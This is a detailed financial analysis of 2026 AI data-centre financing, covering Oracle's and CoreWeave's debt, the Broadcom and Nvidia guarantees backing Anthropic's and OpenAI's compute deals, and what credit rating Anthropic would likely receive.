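### Could Oracle resell the capacity?

Defenders of Oracle reply that other customers would buy the computing capacity. To bring the ratio in the table back to 4.5, Oracle would need EBITDA of $50.6 billion, or $20.5 billion more than it has. The debt figure already includes the rent, so the only costs to add are power, staff and repairs. If those come to $6 billion a year (an assumed figure), Oracle would need $26.5 billion of revenue from resale, or 44% of the price OpenAI agreed to pay. Oracle could therefore resell the capacity at half price and still meet S&P's leverage test.

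That is a substantial cushion, and demand is currently strong. Oracle's contracted revenue had grown to about $664 billion by November, even though the company had started asking for prepayments. But the calculation assumes that new customers arrive quickly. While the buildings stood empty, Oracle would pay about $7.6 billion a year in rent on OpenAI's half of the leases, plus interest on the chips, which would be ageing.

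It also assumes that only OpenAI would be in trouble. If investors stopped funding one leading developer, others might struggle to raise money at the same time, and S&P says demand could reverse this way. More companies, including SpaceX, are also offering computing, and S&P thinks Meta could join them. Oracle might then be reselling into a glut, as the telecom builders' lenders had to.

Oracle will need to resell the capacity even if OpenAI pays in full. Its customers sign contracts of up to five years, so a data centre leased for 15 to 19 years will need new contracts for the last 10 to 14. Chang called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk" and said Oracle's ability to pay the rent depends on AI demand being at least as strong years from now as it is now.

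Oracle may be able to get out of some leases. In September it gave notice of force majeure (a claim that events outside its control excuse it from a contract) over a New Mexico site that may not be ready on time. Edwards (2026) points out in *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider...* that customers of AI data centres might use similar clauses to get out of their contracts. KBRA recommends analysing fixed obligations, capacity contracts and contingent support separately, partly because some are easier to cancel than others.

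### CoreWeave's rating and customers

CoreWeave buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents them out. S&P Global Ratings' *CoreWeave Inc. Assigned 'B+' Issuer Credit Rating, Outlook Stable* (2025) rated CoreWeave's unsecured notes B, one notch below the company's own rating, because S&P expected holders to recover only 10–30% after a default. In April 2026 BondbloX listed the company's ratings as Ba3 from Moody's and BB- from Fitch.

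Microsoft provided 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its three largest customers together provided 72%. At that point, CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt and another $16.3 billion of lease obligations.

Evan Schlossman, whose investment fund holds CoreWeave shares, told Edwards that the company can repay this because it has $103.7 billion of revenue under contract with very creditworthy customers, who must pay whether or not they use the machines. Only 41% of that revenue, or about $42.5 billion, is due through 2028, which is less than the $52 billion of debt and leases even before running costs. Lenders therefore depend on payments well beyond 2028, though CoreWeave won't necessarily run out of money, because much of the debt also falls due later. Microsoft is very unlikely to go bankrupt, but that is less certain of OpenAI,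 another major customer.

### How Meta's credit lifted one loan to A3

On 31 March 2026 CoreWeave announced an $8.5 billion loan rated A3 by Moody's and A (low) by DBRS, the first investment-grade financing of its kind. A3 is six notches above Moody's Ba3 rating for the company itself. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion support the loan.

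*Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a newsletter post that recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt, goes through the loan agreement in detail. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* nevertheless accepts that the high rating is justified. The arrangement works like this:

1. CoreWeave puts the chips into a separate subsidiary, and directs the money from Meta's contract there.
2. The subsidiary borrows the money. Its lenders have first claim on nearly everything it owns, so CoreWeave's other lenders cannot seize the chips.
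3. Meta's payments cover the subsidiary's costs and its loan payments before any cash goes to CoreWeave. DBRS expects $1.20 of available cash for each $1 due on the loan, so that cash could fall by about 17% before the subsidiary ran short.
4. If CoreWeave goes bankrupt, or breaches Meta's contract badly enough to allow termination, the subsidiary keeps all its cash. A default by CoreWeave on its own debts does not automatically put the subsidiary in default.

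The loan's rating therefore depends much more on Meta's finances than on CoreWeave's. In return, the lenders gave up most of their claim on CoreWeave, which promised to pay only in narrow cases, such as if there was fraud or if it put the subsidiary into bankruptcy.

Meta has not guaranteed the loan. It owes money for a working service, and it can pay less if the machines are down for too long or end the contract after a serious breach. The lenders therefore still depend on CoreWeave to install and run the chips, and CoreWeave has fallen behind before. In December 2025, lenders on an earlier loan tied to an OpenAI contract postponed some of the loan's financial tests because deliveries were late.

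A second loan helps show how much the customer matters. In May, CoreWeave announced a $3.1 billion loan for contracts with two unnamed customers that were not investment-grade. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, five notches below the Meta loan, and Fitch rated it BB+. Its interest rate was 4.50 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark overnight rate, while the rate on the floating part of the Meta loan was 2.25 points above SOFR. The difference is about $70 million a year on $3.1 billion.

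Both loans financed similar chips, and the same two banks led them. The May loan even had a guarantee from CoreWeave. Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, concludes that the customer's credit determines the rating and the chips mainly limit the loss after a default. The evidence for the first claim is good, though he acknowledges that some of the price difference may come from selling the May loan to a wider group of investors. Nobody has tested the second claim yet, because no lender has had to sell a large stock of used AI chips after a default.

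### What is left for other lenders

Latham & Watkins (2026), which represented the lenders, describes another secured loan in August, for $2.6 billion, backed by a broader range of customer contracts. Each such loan gives its lenders first claim on more of CoreWeave's chips and revenue. Holders of the company's unsecured notes can rely only on the money its subsidiaries pass up to it after paying their own lenders, which could be nothing if the business runs into trouble.

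Investors drew that distinction sharply in October 2026, when shares and bonds tied to AI were falling. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, gives these prices:

| CoreWeave debt | Interest | Price per $100, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion loan, Meta contracts | SOFR + 2.25% (floating part) | 98.5–99.5 |
| $3.1 billion loan, two speculative-grade customers | SOFR + 4.50% | 99–99.5 |
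| $2.6 billion loan, broader contracts | SOFR + 5.50% | 97.75–98.75 |
| $2.75 billion unsecured notes due 2031 | 9.75% | 79.25 |

The notes yielded about 16% at that price. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had risen to about 1,200 basis points a year, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). That was roughly the extra yield that CCC bonds paid over government bonds a month later. Yet the secured loans had barely fallen in price, including the one rated below investment grade. The customer's credit rating greatly affected the interest rate when CoreWeave borrowed, but in the sell-off a first claim on chips and contracts protected the loans' prices regardless of that rating.

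At 16%, CoreWeave can hardly use unsecured notes to pay for more chips. It could instead pledge more contracts, which would further weaken the existing notes, or sell shares. In September it raised $4.2 billion from notes that investors can convert into shares, at an interest rate of only 2.875%. In November it beat earnings forecasts and raised its guidance for the year (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Both should make selling shares easier.

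## Loans to Anthropic and OpenAI that rest on another company's guarantee

Meta's promise to pay for chips raised the rating of one CoreWeave loan to A3. Anthropic and OpenAI could not do the same for their suppliers, because no large agency had given either company a public investment-grade rating when they signed their biggest deals of 2026. Each instead found a chip supplier that would promise to pay if it did not. In June Broadcom guaranteed most of a $35 billion chip purchase for Anthropic, and in August Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of obligations on a data centre for OpenAI.

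### Anthropic's $35 billion chip deal

Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of computing built on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Broadcom (2026) announced the financing on 9 June with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and Quartz (2026) describe how it works:

1. A unit of Apollo set up a separate company that exists only for this deal. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to it, and it also raised some equity.
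2. The company buys racks of chips as they become ready, drawing the debt in about 16 stages. It should have drawn around $24 billion by summer 2027.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and most of them can also turn to Broadcom.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
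|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | Government yield + 1 point | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

The average rate is about 6%. If the rent repays all the debt in equal instalments over five years, Anthropic will pay about $8.2 billion a year once every rack is running.

### What Broadcom promised

Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) says, without naming Anthropic, that Broadcom guarantees "the customer's lease obligations over 5-year terms". The amount at risk grows as racks arrive, shrinks as the customer pays rent, and cannot exceed $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, which would reduce what it owes.

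The guarantee covers much more than the interest payments The Paypers describes, because the rent also repays the debt. Quartz reports that Broadcom must pay whatever the A1 and A2 holders are still owed after a sale. The $29 billion limit is slightly below the $30 billion of A1 and A2 debt, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt before the last racks arrive.

Suppose the company that owns the racks owes $24 billion on the A notes and $4 billion on the B notes when Anthropic stops paying. If the used racks sell for $10 billion, the A holders take all of it and Broadcom pays them the other $14 billion. The B holders get nothing from the sale or from Broadcom.

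### How much the guarantee is worth

The B notes pay 275 basis points more than the A2 notes. A week before the announcement, Semafor reported that the two sides were discussing 4.75–5% on the guaranteed debt and 8.75–9% on the rest, a gap of about 400 basis points. The final rate was above the reported range for the guaranteed debt and below it for the rest.

The 5.75% interest rate on the financing for Anthropic's chips was still higher than the credit rating of the guarantor, Broadcom, would suggest. S&P rates Broadcom A-, yet SpaceX, rated one or two notches lower, paid 5.35% that month on five-year notes with no collateral. Lenders probably wanted a higher rate because the debt was private and unusual, and they cannot easily sell it.

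Epoch AI treats the 275 basis points as an upper limit on the value of the guarantee, because the A2 holders also get repaid before the B holders. How the gap divides between the guarantee and this seniority depends on what the racks would fetch. For a rough estimate, suppose the gap exactly matches the extra losses that lenders expect, and that a default would come with all $34.5 billion outstanding. If the racks sold for less than 87% of the debt, the B holders would lose everything. The A holders, without Broadcom, would lose the share shown here:

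| Racks sell for | Loss on A notes without Broadcom | Part of gap due to guarantee | Part due to seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the debt | 8% | 22 basis points | 253 |
| 50% of the debt | 42.5% | 117 basis points | 158 |
| 20% of the debt | 77% | 212 basis points | 63 |

The resale value of used AI chips is still untested, so we can only guess which row is correct. CoreWeave's two loans differed mainly in their customers' credit, and their rates were 225 basis points apart, which suggests the bottom row. The guarantee therefore probably accounts for more than half of the gap. On $30 billion of debt, a rate 117 basis points lower would save Anthropic about $350 million a year, and one 212 basis points lower would save about $640 million.

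The guarantee may affect how much a company can borrow even more than the interest rate it pays, because the high-yield market would have difficulty absorbing $30 billion of debt at once.

But debt with a strong guarantor can still carry a high interest rate. Anthropic's racks will sit in data centres that other companies are building with about $15.2 billion of debt. Fluidstack, a computing company, will rent the buildings, Anthropic will pay Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The debt for the Lake Mariner site pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 notes, although Google has a higher credit rating than Broadcom. Google's promise there takes effect only when each lease begins, and until then lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings.

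### KBRA's BB+

In June, KBRA gave Anthropic an issuer rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade, with a stable outlook. The rating was private until the Financial Times obtained documents about it in October. The rating mattered most to buyers of the B notes, who had only Anthropic and the racks to rely on for repayment. Those notes total about $4.4 billion, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*.

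Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue and adjusted operating income, its annualised revenue for the first quarter of 2026 and its forecast for the second quarter. It did not supply free cash flow or EBITDA, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). KBRA estimated both and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. A full model normally projects a company's cash year by year and tests what happens if, for example, growth slows. A score can rank a business's strengths and weaknesses, but it is a poor substitute when the main worry is how long the cash will last.

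The missing EBITDA figure is a serious gap because the main debt ratios depend on it. Actual revenue was $11.5 billion, above the forecast of $10.9 billion, but few people doubted that Anthropic's revenue was growing. KBRA also lacked the detailed terms of up to $42 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic may issue to help pay to lease Broadcom's chips.

The price of the B notes suggests that investors wanted more compensation for default risk than a BB+ rating implies. With government bonds yielding about 4.5%, the notes would return as much as those bonds even if roughly 17% of such notes defaulted within five years and holders recovered nothing. S&P's five-year default rate is 2.9% for companies rated BB+ and 14.7% for those rated B. This doesn't show that KBRA was wrong, because the notes rank last for repayment and investors normally demand more than enough to cover their expected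 losses.

### Are private ratings higher?

Only the borrower and the investors it chooses see a private rating. Insurers can use these ratings to work out how much capital they need, so a borrower that wants to sell debt to insurers has a reason to pick a lenient agency. Smaller agencies issue many of these ratings.

The best-known evidence that private ratings tend to be too high comes from the NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association. In 2024 its analysts compared about a hundred private ratings with their own grades for the same investments. The private ratings averaged nearly three notches higher. For Anthropic, three notches would be the difference between BB+ and B+.

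KBRA and other smaller agencies reject the charge, saying they apply the same standards to private ratings as to public ones. The NAIC later took the report down. The sample of a hundred investments was small, and the regulators' analysts may have been too harsh. Defaults would be a better test, but many of these debts are too recent to have a useful record. KBRA stopped one notch short of the grade that would have helped Anthropic most, which counts slightly in its favour.

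### The October deal

Four months later, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide almost twice as much, $63 billion, for another separate company to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries are due to start in 2027. Broadcom again supports the senior debt, about $43.5 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Early in October, Bloomberg had described a $60 billion version with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. Blackstone's funds would take $9 billion of the junior debt and sell the rest to others.

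| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior, with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior, without it | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Junior share | 13% | 31% |
| Junior interest rate | 8.5% | Reportedly above 10% |

The amount of debt without Broadcom's support more than quadrupled, which makes the deal safer for Broadcom relative to the deal's size. If the debt were fully drawn, Broadcom would owe nothing unless the chips sold for less than 69% of the debt, compared with 87% in June.

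The larger junior share should also make each dollar of junior debt a little safer, because more lenders share the first losses, yet the rate rose. The evidence for a rate above 10% is weak, because 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) repeats the figure from a social-media post. If the figure is right, the rise in government yields accounts for about 60 basis points of the increase. The rest may reflect how much money Anthropic needed at once, or the fall in demand for AI debt that autumn.

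### Nvidia's support for OpenAI

OpenAI's deal covers a site and its power supply rather than chips. SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank, will build and own a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the remaining 3.75, and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia will be the site's only supplier of computing equipment.

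In Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the company says that it covers defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments and part of the site's residual value, but not the full cost of the site. The support begins in phases between 2028 and 2030 and shrinks as OpenAI pays. The $105 billion limit comes from a regulatory filing that Nvidia made the same day. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) quotes the main terms:

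- Nvidia pays only if OpenAI misses its lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease.
- It then owes the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new tenant or a buyer will pay.
- OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia in full.
- The guarantee ends after 20 years, or sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms or achieves "a satisfactory credit rating".

OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia is worth little, because OpenAI would owe the money just after failing to pay its rent. The filing did not include the guaranteed minimum values, which would show how much Nvidia is likely to lose in a default.

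The last condition makes the guarantee a substitute for a credit rating. It also lets a rating agency's decision about OpenAI remove up to $105 billion of support from the project's lenders, who would then depend on OpenAI for the rest of a 20-year lease. Companies rated BBB- often fall back below investment grade, so unless the contracts restore the guarantee after a downgrade, lenders have good reason to want "satisfactory" to mean a rating well above BBB-.

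Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. If OpenAI can't, Nvidia expects to find another tenant, since many companies use its chips and sites with this much power are scarce. State of AI argues that the guarantee comes due only when OpenAI has failed, which is when demand for a huge AI campus would probably be weakest. Oracle would face the same problem if it had to resell OpenAI's capacity.

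When reports in July put Nvidia's guarantee at $250 billion, the company's shares fell 4.5% in a morning and the news "soured the debt market", according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). The final guarantee is $105 billion, still 30 times the $3.5 billion limit on all the data-centre lease guarantees that Nvidia had previously disclosed.

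### Can the guarantors afford it?

If Anthropic defaults, equity investors in the company that owns the racks take the first losses, and the B holders take the next. Broadcom then covers the remaining shortfall up to a limit, so the A holders lose money only if Broadcom cannot pay or the shortfall exceeds that limit.

Broadcom could afford the June deal on its own. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to 3 May, so $29 billion is about eight months' worth. The table shows how its leverage would change if it had to borrow to pay both guarantees in full, using that quarter's EBITDA multiplied by four.

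| Broadcom | Debt | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $66.7 billion | $52 billion | 1.3 |
| After paying $29 billion | $95.7 billion | $52 billion | 1.9 |
| After paying another $43.5 billion | $139.2 billion | $52 billion | 2.7 |
| The same, if chip earnings halve | $139.2 billion | $33 billion | 4.2 |

The last row is a severe case, because the racks would be worth something and the two guarantees are unlikely to peak at the same time. But a default by Anthropic would almost certainly hurt Broadcom's chip sales, so Broadcom would have to pay lenders just as its own earnings fell. Broadcom had also committed to buy $128 billion of goods and services, nearly all by the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Most of that was inventory, and some of the chips might have no buyer if Anthropic defaulted.

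S&P called the June deal credit negative for Broadcom, according to *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026). Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom's plans make that likely. It wants the platform it launched in June to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, and the first deal used up to $29 billion of guarantees for a little over one gigawatt. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would need up to $580 billion of guarantees, far more than Broadcom could credibly promise. Later deals will need either smaller guarantees relative to their size, as October's had, or developers that can borrow on their own credit.

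Besides providing the guarantees, Broadcom sells the chips and has reportedly agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards leasing them. Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, lists such circular relationships among the factors that will decide Anthropic's rating (董, 2026, *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*).

### The comparison with 2008

Liz Hoffman, writing in Semafor before the June deal closed, compared these guarantees to a parent co-signing a first lease. She also compared them to the bond insurance that Ambac and MBIA sold before the 2008 financial crisis. The two insurers covered more than $1 trillion of debt, which took on their AAA ratings. When losses mounted and agencies downgraded the insurers, every bond they had insured lost its AAA rating too. Hoffman worries about the line between "credit enhancing and credit laundering".

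The comparison is accurate about how a downgrade spreads. If an agency cuts Broadcom's rating, it will probably cut the A notes as well, even if Anthropic has never missed a payment. But the guarantees are much less fragile than the ones in 2008. Ambac and MBIA had well under $20 billion of shareholders' capital between them, so small losses on what they insured were enough to ruin them. Broadcom had $88 billion of shareholders' equity in May, and its main business is selling chips and software. Its rating would also have to fall four notches, from A- to BB+, before the A notes lost the investment-grade status that many of their buyers need.

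Ambac and MBIA did have the advantage of insuring many kinds of debt, including many American city and state bonds that kept paying. Both of Broadcom's big guarantees depend on Anthropic, and Nvidia's depends on OpenAI. Lucent is the closer precedent in that respect. It made telephone equipment, and in the late 1990s it lent money to telecom builders so that they could buy its products. When the builders failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers, and its bonds were downgraded to junk.

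## Anthropic and OpenAI on their own credit

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch by 23 November 2026. Anthropic had sold shares to the public a few days earlier, so lenders could read its accounts. It had far more cash than debt, but it had promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Bond managers expected a BB rating, and S&P's published method gives a similar one. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and what outsiders know about it suggests a lower rating than Anthropic's.

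### Is Anthropic losing money?

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Amazon's notes convert into a fixed number of Anthropic shares, so accounting rules require Anthropic to record a loss when its shares rise in value. Lenders can ignore this loss because no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss for the period was $1.3 billion.

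| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for its third-quarter loss, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

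The adjusted margin leaves out the donation charges and pay in shares. At 15% of revenue, the adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion. S&P does not deduct pay in shares either, so its EBITDA figure for Anthropic would probably be positive. Even with the donation charges counted as an ordinary cost, Anthropic would have made roughly $0.5 billion in the quarter before adding back depreciation. (In October, Anthropic had told investors to expect revenue of $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg report that put the adjusted margin at 11%.)

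Free cash flow is harder to establish. Mowshowitz gives a positive first-half cash flow of $3.9 billion but does not say whether this is before or after capital spending. Anthropic's cash balances allow a rough check. It had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, or $131.6 billion without its $15 billion credit line. Unless Anthropic raised new money over the summer, it therefore spent about as much as it took in.

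Anthropic does not expect that to last. It must pay for much of its infrastructure before the computing brings in revenue, and it warned investors of "a significant use of net cash in operating and investing activities".

### Debt and commitments

许, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had no debt at the end of June, but 董 reports $6.2 billion, all in convertible notes held by Amazon. The Financial Times probably left out the notes because Amazon will almost certainly take shares instead of cash.

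According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the notes convert at about $3.37 a share, while the public paid $83, so Amazon's $6.2 billion claim was worth about $152.8 billion in shares. A cap on Amazon's ownership let only 16% of the notes convert when Anthropic listed. The other $5.2 billion or so will convert as room opens up under the cap, or Anthropic will repay it in cash at maturity.

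By 董's count in October, Anthropic could borrow up to $77 billion more through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. Less may be left now because Google has since used one of its options to buy shares.

The commitments are far larger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) gives the schedule from the final prospectus, which works out as follows:

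| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. Its commitments would use up all of that over the next twelve months, and nearly twice as much in each of the following three years. The $900 billion total is still less alarming than some investors have suggested, because only about half is due by the end of 2030. Craig Manchuck, a fund manager at Osterweis Capital Management, spoke of that sum as due "over the next two years".

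Three suppliers account for about a third of the total. Anthropic has promised $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, about $125.2 billion over five years for chips leased under the Broadcom arrangement, and at least $47.2 billion to Microsoft by June 2033.

About $186.2 billion of the commitments, or 21%, are subject to conditions or can be cancelled before the supplier delivers. That fits an earlier draft of the prospectus, which listed at least $518 billion of commitments and described 80% as non-cancellable, according to Reuters as cited in QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026).

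### How long the cash would last

News reports give several totals for Anthropic's share sale because the underwriters bought extra shares and seven suppliers invested separately. Anthropic announced the base sale on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026) and gave the final totals two days later (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Raised | Received by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Base share sale | $81.3 billion | $79.4 billion |
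| Extra shares for the underwriters | $12.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to suppliers | $26.0 billion | $26.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$119.5 billion** | **$117.6 billion** |

Existing shareholders received the difference of about $2 billion. Adding $117.6 billion to September's liquidity gives about $264 billion before fees.

The next table shows how long this would last if Anthropic paid all its commitments on schedule, spent another $12 billion a year (an assumed figure) on salaries and other costs, and raised no more money. The months run from the end of September 2026.

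| Revenue | With September's liquidity | With the share sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 29 months |
| Half the third-quarter rate | 24 months | 39 months |
| Third-quarter rate, no growth | 38 months | Past the end of 2030 |

In the last case, Anthropic would still have about $50 billion at the end of 2030, when its yearly commitments drop sharply. Without the share sale, it would have run out of money in late 2029 even with steady revenue.

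The calculation leaves out taxes and capital spending beyond the commitments. It also assumes that Anthropic stops signing contracts, which Mowshowitz thinks it cannot do because it will need more computing. But some of the conditional contracts may never take effect. Anthropic would need revenue of about $129 billion a year to cover its costs from late 2027 to 2030, 1.9 times its third-quarter rate. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be enough.

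### Applying S&P's tests

Anthropic's customer base has become less concentrated. Two customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, above the 10% that S&P uses as a guide for software companies. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, and the five largest provided about 25%, according to Sacra. The next five cannot have provided more than that, so the ten largest provided at most about 50%, which is S&P's other guide.

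The quality of that revenue is less certain. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But many large customers have no long-term contract and could switch to another model. Galileo Research (2026) estimated in May that subscriptions brought in 10–15% of revenue, while 70–75% came from customers who pay by usage. S&P's benchmark for a strong software company is more than 70% recurring revenue, so Anthropic's score depends on whether S&P treats habitual use as recurring.

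Profitability is a weakness. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) at about 44%, well below that of most software companies. A "fair" business score seems most likely, though "weak" or "satisfactory" could also be defended.

Anthropic's financial ratios are excellent for now. If its business is at least fair, S&P can subtract cash from debt, which leaves no net debt. Even if S&P ignores the cash, $5.2 billion of notes is about half of a year's adjusted profit at the third-quarter rate. Its financial risk is therefore "minimal", or two categories worse if S&P considers the cash flow highly volatile. The starting grades in S&P's table are:

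| Anthropic's business | Ordinary cash flow | Highly volatile cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | a/a- | bbb/bbb- |
| Fair | bbb/bbb- | bb+ |
| Weak | bb+ | bb |

S&P also looks two years ahead, when more of the leases will have begun. If Anthropic pays the $125.2 billion of chip rent in equal instalments, the leases are worth about $103 billion at a 7% interest rate. S&P treats rent as a repayment of debt rather than a running cost, so counting the leases as debt also adds the $25 billion yearly rent to EBITDA. If Anthropic still had $10 billion a year left after rent, as it does at the third-quarter rate, its EBITDA would be about $35 billion. Its debt would then be about 2.9 times EBITDA, even if it had spent all its cash. S&P scores that as "intermediate", and a company with a "fair" business would start at bb+.

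Long leases on buildings add more debt relative to EBITDA. Each dollar of yearly rent adds about $4.10 of debt on a five-year lease and $10.60 on a 20-year one, but only one dollar of EBITDA in either case. Anthropic has signed some very long leases, including one for 20 years at a data-centre campus in Kentucky.

The cash helps less than its size suggests, because at these starting grades S&P gives no extra notch for liquidity.

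Financial policy could lower Anthropic's rating by a notch or more. Its commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 董. Its commitment to Google grew by nearly $7 billion in the week between two versions of its prospectus. Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic did not promise in its prospectus to maintain an investment-grade rating.

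But long computing contracts also make Anthropic more profitable by replacing expensive short-term ones. If the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term contracts had cost a third less, Anthropic would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.1 billion instead of a loss. A rating agency that penalises every new commitment would miss this benefit, though Anthropic only saves money if it uses the computing it has agreed to buy.

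Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes an unusual governance structure, in which a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, which gives outsiders more power to restrain the founders than SpaceX's directors have over Musk. Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly, so it might delay a profitable model for safety reasons, although it would still have to pay its debts.

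Finally, S&P compares the company with its peers, and Anthropic's short record could lower its rating by another notch. BB+ seems the most likely rating, the same one KBRA privately gave Anthropic in June. S&P could assign BBB- if it trusts the forecasts, or BB if it takes a harsh view of the commitments.

### What the $15 billion credit line shows

In September, Anthropic replaced a bank credit line of about $3 billion with a five-year, $15 billion line from a group of lenders led by Morgan Stanley. The new line is secured, but the banks will release the collateral and related guarantees, subject to conditions, if at least two of Moody's, S&P and Fitch rate Anthropic investment-grade. KBRA's rating does not count toward the two.

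The interest rate also depends on the rating. Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points over a benchmark rate if it were rated A, and 1.25 points if rated BBB-. If it borrowed the full credit line, the difference would be $75 million a year, far less than its computing bills.

The collateral matters more, especially to buyers of Anthropic's unsecured bonds. Suppose Anthropic sells $25 billion of such bonds, draws its full $15 billion credit line and then fails. A buyer pays $50 billion for the business, and suppliers claim $100 billion for broken contracts. If the banks have collateral, they take $15 billion, and bondholders and suppliers share the remaining $35 billion, or 28 cents on the dollar. If the banks have released the collateral, all the creditors share the $50 billion and receive 36 cents on the dollar.

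That difference could affect a split rating. If Moody's and Fitch rated Anthropic investment-grade and S&P rated it BB+, the banks could release their collateral. S&P could then rate the bonds BB+ instead of BB if it expected recovery above 30%. Two investment-grade ratings would also be enough for the bonds to enter Bloomberg's investment-grade index.

### The bankers' case

Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs have been "lobbying" the agencies to rate Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade once the two companies list, according to a Financial Times report that GlobalCapital cites. 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级* summarises the banks' argument that fast-growing revenue, large cash reserves and strong demand outweigh the heavy spending and rapid changes in the technology. The banks have an interest in the result because they would expect to earn fees from selling the bonds.

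They also cite SpaceX's investment-grade ratings. Anthropic compares favourably with SpaceX on recent cash flow. SpaceX's free cash flow was −$14.1 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's cash held roughly steady in the summer of 2026. Anthropic also now has more than twice as much liquidity as SpaceX had when it was rated.

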